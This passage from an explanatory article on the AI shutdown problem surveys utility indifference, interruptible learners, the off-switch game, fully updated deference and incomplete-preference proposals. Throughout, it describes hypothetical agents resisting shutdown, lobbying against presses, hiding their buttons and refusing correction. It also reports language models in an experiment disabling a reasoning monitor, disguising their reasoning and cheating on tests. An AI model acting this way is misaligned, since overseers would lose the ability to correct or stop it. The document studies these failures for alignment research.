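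Cutting the link may lead the agent to go to some trouble to prepare for an outcome that can't happen. Suppose an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails is already in place and can't be removed, and nothing presses the button on heads. The agent's calculation still gives tails without a press just as much weight as the outcomes that can happen. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent could end up giving the actual world a probability at or near zero, but treats the question as open.

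### Indifference and sensible bets

Each of these rules fails in some cases, and there is a general reason why. Suppose we want an agent to pursue a utility function U without caring whether some event occurs. Two requirements seem natural.

- *Sensible bets.* If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *No paying for influence.* If one action has a higher expected utility than another given the event, and also given that the event doesn't occur, the agent prefers it.

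An agent that meets both requirements in every situation must have cyclic preferences. To see why, suppose the event is a press of the coffee machine's button. The machine can show a green light, which makes the probability of a press 0.1, or a red light, which makes it 0.9. It can also order beans, which are worth 1 if nobody presses the button, or a dust cover, which is worth 1 if someone does. The supplier charges 0.1 for whichever item the light makes more likely to be useful.

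| Action | Utility if someone presses | Utility if nobody does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, beans | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Green light, cover | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Red light, cover | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Red light, beans | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Sensible betting requires the machine to prefer beans to the cover under a green light, and the cover to beans under a red one. Not giving anything up for influence requires it to prefer the cover under a green light to the cover under a red one, since it does better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses. For the same reason, it must prefer beans under a red light to beans under a green one. Its preferences therefore form a cycle: it prefers green with beans to green with the cover, green with the cover to red with the cover, red with the cover to red with beans, and red with beans to green with beans.

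An ordinary maximiser of U does not meet the second requirement. It prefers beans under a green light to beans under a red one, which amounts to giving up 0.1 to avoid a press. The compensated agent considers only the column for no press, so it bets badly. It orders beans even under a red light, although it will probably be switched off before they arrive. It would stake a million against a penny that nobody will press. An agent that gives each column a fixed weight of one half also bets badly, because it orders the dust cover under a green light.

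How much this matters depends on what the figures in the first column stand for. A designer may be content with a machine that makes no plans for what happens to it after shutdown, and then its bad bets do no harm. But if the machine bets the café's savings, people will still need the money after they press the button. The proof rules out a shutdown button that meets both requirements everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a safe one, so a designer has to decide where her machine may break one of the requirements.

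### Learners that ignore interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong asked a narrower question about whether a machine that learns by trial and error will learn to avoid or seek interruptions in which people temporarily take control of it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), they proved that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already ignore interruptions and that others, such as Sarsa, can easily be made to.

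Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for crossing the lobby and 8 for going round the back, but half the time a guard stops it in the lobby and it earns nothing. Q-learning values a place by the best thing the robot could do next. When the guard stops it, the robot learns that standing still in the lobby is worth nothing, but the best thing to do there is still to carry on, so the lobby keeps its value of 10 and the robot keeps using it. Sarsa instead uses what the robot actually did next, so the lobby's value falls to 5 and the robot starts going round the back, or shuts the guard in his office if it can. The remedy is to update Sarsa after an interruption as though the robot had gone on to do the best thing.

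Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best behaviour while following a different one, whereas Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns about the behaviour it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this difference doesn't predict which learners adapt to interruptions, since one way of extending Sarsa to handle interruptions behaves like Q-learning in the long run.

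Like the compensated agent of Theorem 5, the Q-learner acts as if it will always be free to carry on. The compensated agent does so because of its utilities, even though it may know that the button will be pressed. According to Arbital, the Q-learner does so because it can't represent an interruption, a kind of blindness that a generally intelligent machine probably wouldn't share. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the learner can't modify itself, so their result doesn't cover a machine that might remove its own button. Newspapers reported that they had solved the off-switch problem, but according to Arbital, neither is known to have claimed this.

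### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) returns to agents that foresee everything, and simulates one that runs a car factory. The agent can build ten cars in each of 25 steps. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. Unless the agent intervenes, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

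The agent can also build one fewer car and lobby for a later press. Each step of lobbying reduces its utility by 2, while each step of delay adds 10, the difference between ten petrol cars and ten electric ones. In the simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to delay the press, and when one step of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the press never happened.

In one set of runs, Holtman removed the agent's incentive to lobby by making an electric car worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The designers would have to know the right value before starting the agent, because if they chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent itself compute the balancing amount at the moment of the press. If we ignore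 the discount on later rewards, the agent loses 190 from a press with 19 steps to go, so the compensation would have to be 190.

Holtman claims to prove that agents of this kind meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions, including the one about new agents, and have an incentive to protect the main parts of their own safety layer. The proofs hold for a large class of "non-hostile" universes. In others, something may be strong enough to break the safety layer, and Holtman leaves open what an agent should do after a successful attack. Hudson objects that a related design of Holtman's works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. It isn't clear that this objection applies to the car factory paper, whose model includes the agent, its helpers and the people around it in one physical world.

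Holtman mentions a later analysis of an agent that provably meets all the conditions and is still less corrigible than one would like. Hudson cites a different list of requirements, from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The agent should shut down on request, keep a human well enough informed to request shutdown when that would be beneficial, and make sure that shutting down does no harm. Compensation supplies only the first of these. A compensated coffee machine won't give up anything to hide a fault from its owner or to report one, and the example of the grinders shows how little weight it gives to stopping safely. Indifference is therefore enough only when the normal utility function already gives the machine reason to keep people informed and to remain safe to switch off.

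### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's remedy, which lets the agent refuse shutdown requests and then pays it a little for accepting them, can be written as a rule for changing almost any goal. Give every action a two versions, a₀, which refuses any update to the agent's goal, and a₁, which accepts it. A shutdown counts as an update. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it does a in situation s, refuses updates and goes on pursuing that goal. The new rewards are

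R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action, which it receives after choosing the action and before carrying it out. Nothing that happens during the action can change the reward, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own goal or with whatever calculates the score.

Like the compensated agent, this one acts as though it will never be shut down, but it doesn't misjudge the coin. Q(s, a₀) is calculated on the assumption that the agent would refuse a press, not that nobody presses, and refusing a press doesn't turn tails into heads. Building the arm is worth 5 minus its cost, so the agent just watches the toss.

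The machine still gains 0.01 by leaving out the stop command, because no score includes a shutdown that takes effect. Hudson deals with this through an extension for new agents. The machine may also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, so it loses nothing by making them obedient, and it incurs a penalty larger than any possible difference in Q for creating one that doesn't both accept updates and pass the same property on. With this extension, Hudson claims to meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions. But the designer needs to know which actions create disobedient agents. Hudson assumes that she has a list, and suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would leave out the grinders' software.

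Hudson proves that, until the first request for an update, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as an agent with that goal would. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent lets people interrupt it halfway through an action. The proofs assume that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption fails if people treat agents differently according to their goals, though Hudson expects people to be more cooperative towards corrigible agents. In practice, the agent also needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused an update. Because training teaches it to accept updates, some refusals have to take effect during training to provide those estimates.

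The August 2026 version of the paper reports three experiments. The first extended the grid example to two shutdown squares, each with its own disabling button and a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. One square represented an official shutdown request, which the agent could refuse, and the other an unofficial one. With both squares active, transformed agents accepted the official request in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the most one could expect. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6%, and agents with a large reward for shutting down in 9%. Agents that could not refuse usually disabled the official square.

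In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation, with acceptance rates of 96% and 98% respectively. Where fruit was scarce, the rates were 74% with the large reward and 95% with the transformation. Agents with the large reward also tended to pass over ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit, as expected when agents are rewarded for being corrected. These experiments are useful checks that the method can be learned, but the worlds are tiny and their designer decided in advance what counted as an official request.

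For the third, Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and said that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it noticed. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost nothing. They still cheated about nine times in ten, as intended, because the transformation preserves the original goal. This is weak evidence for the transformation because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply follows instructions would produce the same result. Hudson expects a model to learn the behaviour more robustly if the transformed goal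 is used in training, but didn't test this.

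## Does uncertainty about its utility make an agent accept correction?

Compensation makes an agent indifferent to its off switch, but an agent that is unsure of its own utility function may have a reason to keep the switch working, because the person who controls it might know something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea with two players, a robot and a human.

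The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know what it is. It is considering an act that would give her utility U. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

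Suppose the coffee machine is considering moving the café to a new blend. It believes the change has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the owner and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and switching off has an expected utility of 0. If the machine waits, the owner approves a good change and refuses a bad one, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

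Waiting is never worse than the other two options if the human always chooses what is best for her. She allows the act when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, whatever U turns out to be, so it is also at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision reveals which it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the reasoning behind Good's theorem about free information.

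The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a general framework that the same four researchers had already proposed. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from her behaviour. In the cooperative version, the machine tries to maximise a person's reward but cannot observe it, so it has to treat her behaviour as evidence of what the reward is. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday, the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot that only follows its instructions tries to get past her, but one that is trying to find out what she wants stays at home.

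All this depends on the human's choice being connected with U. If the coffee machine's plug has an even chance of falling out of the wall, whether or not the new blend is a good idea, then waiting to see if it falls out is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The machine would do better to secure the plug and change the blend, which is worth 2.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

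0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the machine acts without asking her once e exceeds 0.4. At e = 0.4 she is right six times in ten, as often as the machine would be by itself. More generally, if the machine believes the change is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, it stops asking once her error rate exceeds 1 − p.

| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the machine acts |
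|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A machine that is confident about its utility gains little from asking its owner, so it will ask only if the owner rarely makes mistakes. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking, and it loses if the owner sometimes errs.

People probably make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that the human allows an act of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, she chooses wrongly about 27% of the time when U is 10 or −10, and about 48% of the time when it is 1 or −1. It is still worth asking an owner like this about the new blend, since her mistakes reduce the value of waiting by 2.7, from 6 to 3.3.

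If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act of utility U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit of her overruling depending on U, and the second is the utility that would be lost if her overruling were as random as the plug. With a human who never errs, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 for U, the advantage is 3.91 − 0.84 = 3.07. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the advantage is less than 0.01.

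For some machines, a small or negative advantage is appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, because its goal of driving there safely is not in doubt and she is a poor judge of whether it is doing so.

A designer might try to keep a machine asking before it acts by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. A machine that knows nothing about what its owner likes can't tell which change to propose.

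Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any belief about U and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. They treat her as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she maximises her real utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative. Since she has only two choices, this covers every way of getting the decision wrong. The robot's best action then depends on five numbers:

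- p, the probability that the act is good
- g, the average gain if it is good
- l, the average loss if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is good
- r₋, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

Acting is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l, and waiting is worth p·r₊·g − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·l. (The main theorem in the paper prints r₋ where this formula has 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct term.) Waiting is therefore better than acting when

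(1 − p)·r₋·l > p·(1 − r₊)·g,

which means that the harm she prevents outweighs the good she blocks.

Her overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to whether the agent should wait for her. Suppose a change has a 0.95 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.05 chance of being worth −100, so that acting without asking is worth 4.5. A nervous owner stops every bad change but also blocks 40% of the good ones. She is wrong 38% of the time, yet waiting for her is worth 0.95 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.7. An owner who approves everything is wrong only 5% of the time, but waiting for her is worth 4.5, the same as not asking.

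### Answers that mislead

A machine may also doubt whether it has understood the answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even a small doubt of this kind can stop it deferring. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Rob asks and Alice's answer always reflects her preference, she will approve with probability 0.9. Her utility when she approves averages 45, so asking has an expected utility of 40.5.

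But Rob may mishear her, and she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In Stuart Russell's original version, Rob is less confident, with a range from −40 to 60, and asking remains worthwhile until ε reaches nearly 31%. Neth observes that at any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough.

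Rob still wants to know what Alice thinks, but deferring commits it to doing what she says. If Rob could hear her answer and then make its own choice, listening could never lower its expected utility. With ε at 2%, though, it would book the hotel even after she had said no, because the booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if it has a reasonable prior (the probabilities it starts with), since a refusal is more likely to be a mistake when there was good reason to expect approval. But the approach appealed to designers because they can't write down a utility function that captures what people want, and the right prior over such functions is presumably just as hard to write down. In a higher-stakes example Neth gives, also from Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange forever. If Rob is confident enough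 that people would approve, it goes ahead without asking.

The case for deferring also depends on the agent valuing learning. Risk-averse agents such as Rico sometimes don't, and Neth adds that the same is true of some agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will revise its credences correctly on new evidence. Exact revision can take an impractical amount of computation, so an agent that understands its own limits should expect to make some mistakes. In the earlier choice between A and B, finding out which utility function was right raised the agent's expected utility from 5 to 8. If the agent expects to draw the opposite conclusion from the answer with probability x, asking has an expected utility of 8(1 − x), which is less than 5 once x exceeds 0.375. Neth reports that, for any chance of revising incorrectly,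 there is some situation in which it is rational to refuse free information.

The model also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to players who see only part of the situation. If the coffee machine knows that the supplier of the current blend is going bankrupt and the machine's owner doesn't, her refusal is weak evidence that the change would be bad for her.

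None of this shows that machines would often refuse to defer. Neth replies that a single refusal could do irreversible harm, and that misleading answers are too common to assume refusals would be rare. Both points are reasonable, though how often a machine would refuse depends on its confidence as well as people's errors.

### Mistakes in the design

So far, the machine has had an accurate idea of which utility functions are possible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. In his examples, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is a fact about her that only she knows and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine in ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine tries to maximise 2 + 52θ.

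| | If θ is 0 | If θ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty machine | 2 | 54 |

The human recommends an action, and the machine assumes that her advice is almost always right. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because it expects at least 2 from it and only 1 from the safe one. If it learns from her advice that θ is 1, that only raises the value it expects from the risky action. In one case in twenty, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Her average loss from these cases is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than she can gain from the rest, since no action is worth more than 2.

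Letting the human order a shutdown partway through the risky action doesn't help. The faulty machine's expected payoff is at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so it carries on. If the programmer instead makes the machine shut down automatically on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine doesn't follow the recommendation. Her payoff is then 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

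The automatic shutdown fails if the machine can avoid the point where it would receive the command. The faulty machine takes this detour to remove the small risk that a human will, by its standards, stop it by mistake. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the machine receives as much utility for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. The machine then accepts shutdown if the detour lowers its expected utility at all, but takes the detour if that raises it even slightly.

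Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the faulty machine has the wrong beliefs about what its actions are worth. A trial period might not expose the fault either. Carey considers a proposal in which a machine obeys people for a while and starts to rely on its own judgement only if its model has predicted their instructions well. Suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the machine does the bad one whenever it chooses for itself. During the trial, people keep recommending the good action, and the machine predicts every recommendation correctly. It passes the trial and does the bad action from then on, so if the good action is shutting down, the machine never shuts down again.

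Uncertainty alone would protect a machine from such mistakes only if the machine had suitable doubts about every part of its design that could be wrong. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately, that overrides the rest of the program, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a design could fit within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but uncertainty about utility doesn't provide it.

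### Fully updated deference

Even without programming errors, the machine's reason to defer weakens as it learns. When the coffee machine's confidence in the new blend rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the advantage of asking falls from 4 to 0.1. Once the machine expects to learn nothing more from its owner, it has no reason to wait for her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the problem starts earlier, because a capable machine can predict that it will reach this point.

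Suppose a machine is pursuing U₁ when its programmers move to press the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that the right utility function is equally likely to be U₂ or U₃. It also believes that people know which one is right and will pursue it fairly well after shutting the machine down. With illustrative numbers, its options are as follows.

| Plan | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected utility |
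|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue U₃ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pursue a compromise | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the machine couldn't avoid shutdown and then find out which utility function to pursue, it would shut down, even though it is better than people at pursuing either function once it knows which is right. But if it can find out by giving up 1 unit of utility, avoiding shutdown is worth 9. The off-switch game doesn't include this option because the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

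A designer can't avoid this problem by making it impossible to learn whether U₂ or U₃ is right. The machine defers because it believes that people will act differently depending on which is right, so it can learn the answer by watching them. If their behaviour had no connection with the answer, the machine would have no reason to defer to them and would eventually average the two functions, as with the coin in the sealed box.

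A machine's refusal to stop may do little harm if its ideal target is what its designers intended, but it is dangerous if the machine's rule leads to the wrong target. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off to avoid being drugged. Its uncertainty about its utilities is only about which drug is better. A programmer's complaint may show that she is unsatisfied, but under the agent's fixed rule that is only a reason to try a different drug.

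Arbital adds that the agent would also resist attempts to change the rule. With a different rule, it would end up with a different target, which would be a loss by its current rule, just as a change of goal is for an agent with a single utility function.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine needs people only until they have told it that the colour is red. This example is deliberately extreme. The post goes too far in claiming that the same argument holds if the machine's final utility function differs from people's by only 0.1%. According to Arbital, a small difference may cause no conflict, because a machine that expects people to do nearly as well by its standards may lose more than it gains by resisting them.

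To keep deferring, a machine would have to believe that its own reasoning about its utilities will reach the wrong answer even after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people are trying to stop it. Arbital compares this with a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he will have made the wrong choice. Some decision theories can represent the traveller's situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them would give a machine the right kind of self-doubt.

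### What deference in practice requires

When Astral Codex Ten put the objection to him, Stuart Russell replied that the machine would allow shutdown because it starts from a weak prior over utility functions and converges on one only gradually, so for most of that time it has a lot to learn. He also rejected the complaint that a learning rule merely moves the problem up a level, arguing that someone who can't guess the square root of a huge number still makes progress by writing a procedure that finds square roots and proving that it works.

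Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads to a utility function people don't want, having learned it from them gives the machine no more reason to let them shut it down. This is compatible with Stuart Russell's position, which concerns a machine that is still learning, because Yudkowsky is describing where the learning leads. A participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, but also accepts that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is information to gain.

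Whether a machine with much to learn would defer depends mainly on its prior. The prior must give some probability to what people really want, and the machine must interpret their behaviour well enough for that probability to grow. Otherwise, the machine becomes more confident in the wrong function as it learns. It also mustn't be more confident than its evidence justifies, since an overconfident machine acts without asking, as Rob does with the hotel. And people must answer the machine's questions correctly often enough to make waiting for their answers worthwhile.

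The machine must also do better by letting people stop it than by resisting and learning in some other way. In the table, avoiding shutdown was worth 9 because neither U₂ nor U₃ valued people's ability to stop the machine. If both subtracted 3 for overriding people, avoiding shutdown would be worth 6 and the machine would shut down. A good prior would presumably give such functions a lot of weight, since most people would object to a machine that refused to stop. The designer would then have to make sure the machine still valued people's control after it had learned everything else.

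A machine has less reason to resist shutdown if the shutdown is temporary. If it expects its owner to answer its question and switch it back on, it loses only some time, so a pause could be worth nearly 10 in the table. But this assumes that she leaves its rule unchanged. If she stops the machine to replace a rule she now thinks is mistaken, it expects to come back with a different target, and it has the same reason to resist as the agent with the drugs.

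## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences leave its switch alone?

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction only while it still has something to learn. Another approach is to design an agent that never prefers a longer run to a shorter one, so that it gains nothing by delaying its shutdown, however much it knows. Indifference between the two runs would disappear as soon as either got slightly better, so the agent needs a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can survive such improvements. The idea grew out of three theorems about shutdown buttons that Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024).

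### When an agent interferes with its button

As before, the coffee machine expects a press with probability 0.5 if it leaves its shutdown button alone, 0.1 if it hides the button and 0.9 if it sets off a false alarm. Thornley's first theorem assumes that these actions affect only how likely a press is, not what happens afterwards. Soares and colleagues had proved similar results for agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley's agent only has to meet six weaker conditions:

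1. Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. It predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each action, and judges the actions by these predictions.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, as long as everything else is the same.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
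5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Suppose such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. According to the theorem, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one.

The coffee machine illustrates the proof. By the second condition, the machine treats leaving the button alone as an even chance of running on or shutting down, and hiding it as a 0.9 chance of running on. If it prefers running on, the sixth condition implies that it prefers the higher chance of running on, so it hides the button. A history in which the machine hid the button and ran on differs slightly from one in which it left the button alone and ran on, but the third and fourth conditions let us treat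 the two as equally good.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between running on and stopping. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent with complete preferences will rarely lack such a preference. He imagines an artificial research assistant that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. By transitivity, it then prefers a short run with four facts to the long run with two, and a long run with three facts to the short run with three. Each of the six possible short runs can therefore tie with at most one of the six long runs, so the assistant has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

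Unlike the first theorem, the third shows that an agent with complete preferences will give something up to influence its button, if it is patient enough to accept less now in return for more later. Suppose the assistant would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between being shut down tonight and being idle tomorrow before shutdown. It can find 50 facts today and let someone shut it down tonight, or spend today preventing the shutdown and find 101 facts tomorrow. It chooses the second option and gives up the 50 facts it could have found today. A more patient assistant would give up more. Designers could make it less patient, but then it would also be less useful.

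Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a better design. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its button, its designers must make it violate at least one of the conditions. They could train it to dislike tampering, which violates the third. But they couldn't tell whether it had learned to dislike tampering in general or only the particular tricks they had punished, or whether the aversion would hold when tampering was unusually tempting. Compensating terms like Armstrong's violate the first condition, and have the problems with grinders and coin tosses described earlier. Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible and helpful to drop, but he set out to explore dropping completeness.

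### What a request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent's unconditional preferences. He compares the agent with his dog, which picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers dropping it if ordered to. To find out how a machine responds to a request, we need to add the request to the model.

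A request changes the machine's beliefs. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the coffee machine and stopping is worth 0. Its owner asks it to stop, and it concludes that there is a 0.05 chance that continuing would start a fire, which it values at −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5, so the machine now prefers to stop. It can still meet all six conditions, but the theorem now implies that it would help with the shutdown. The same reasoning applies in the off-switch game.

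A request also changes the histories that the machine ranks. After a request, a machine that cares about what people want may prefer leaving its button alone to hiding it, even if everything else is the same. It then violates the third condition.

Both parts of the reply assume that the machine has some concern for people. The danger of a fire will move it only if it treats the owner's request as evidence of that danger and values the café as well as the coffee, and it will mind disobeying only if it cares about the request itself. Thorstad accepts this, but holds that those who expect a catastrophe have to defend the assumption that the machine has no such concern. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that agents would carry on after an emphatic warning of disaster. He considers the existing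 tests, in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, too limited to settle the question.

The reply is more convincing for an agent that has already received a request than for one that expects a request later. Thorstad's dog would rather eat undisturbed than hear the order and obey it, so the dog has a reason to stay out of earshot. A machine that obeys only because it dislikes disobeying does better if nobody can reach the button, and may hide it before anyone asks. A machine that wants to avoid fires has no reason to hide the button, because the machine would learn of a fire from the request. Thorstad's version of the problem requires the agent not to prevent requests, so his reply depends mainly on the machine valuing the information in a request.

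### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent doesn't care about people. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe it as a backstop in case an agent learns the wrong goals. A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions up to shutdown. Under the proposal, the agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, and a preference gap between any two trajectories of different lengths.

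Suppose someone will shut the coffee machine down either at noon or at six. If it stops at noon, the machine would rather have made three cups than two, and if it stops at six, it would rather have made eight than seven. But it has no preference between three cups by noon and eight by six, and it would still have none if the eight became eighty. So it doesn't prefer running until six to stopping at noon, and the first theorem gives it no reason to hide its button. The second theorem doesn't apply, because the machine's preferences are incomplete. The machine could also avoid the money pump that exploits gaps in preferences by remembering which options it has turned down.

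Cullen and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An agent that meets Thornley's condition and can directly choose how long it runs therefore picks a length at random, then does as well as it can within that length.

An agent that chooses at random may still interfere with its switch. If the coffee machine could disable its button without giving anything up, it might do so half the time. The proposal removes only the machine's reason to sacrifice anything to influence the button. That may be enough in practice, since interfering with a button usually takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task.

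### When the length is uncertain

Most of a machine's actions lead to lotteries over trajectories of different lengths, and a condition that only covers single trajectories may not rank these lotteries. In the following example, hiding the button takes as long as making one cup of coffee.

| Action | Cups if shut down at noon | Cups if shut down at six | Chance of shutdown at noon | Expected cups |
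|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Hide the button | 2 | 7 | 0.1 | 6.5 |

A machine that maximises the expected number of cups hides the button. To rule this out, Thornley needs a further principle, which Cullen and colleagues call Neutrality+. Under this principle, roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each trajectory length as fixed. Hiding the button loses one cup whether the trajectory is short or long, so it is worse by one cup whatever those probabilities are. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that agents satisfy Neutrality+ if they have preferences only between trajectories of the same length and meet some other conditions.

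This kind of agent still prepares for both lengths, unlike Armstrong's compensated agent, which plans as though nobody will press the button. If a different recipe yields four cups by noon and eight by six, the machine uses it.

However, the earlier proof still applies to agents with gaps in their preferences. No agent without cyclic preferences can both bet sensibly and refuse to give anything up for influence. In the example with the red and green lights, a machine that treats the probability of a press as fixed below one half shows the red light and orders beans, even though the red light makes a press 90% likely.

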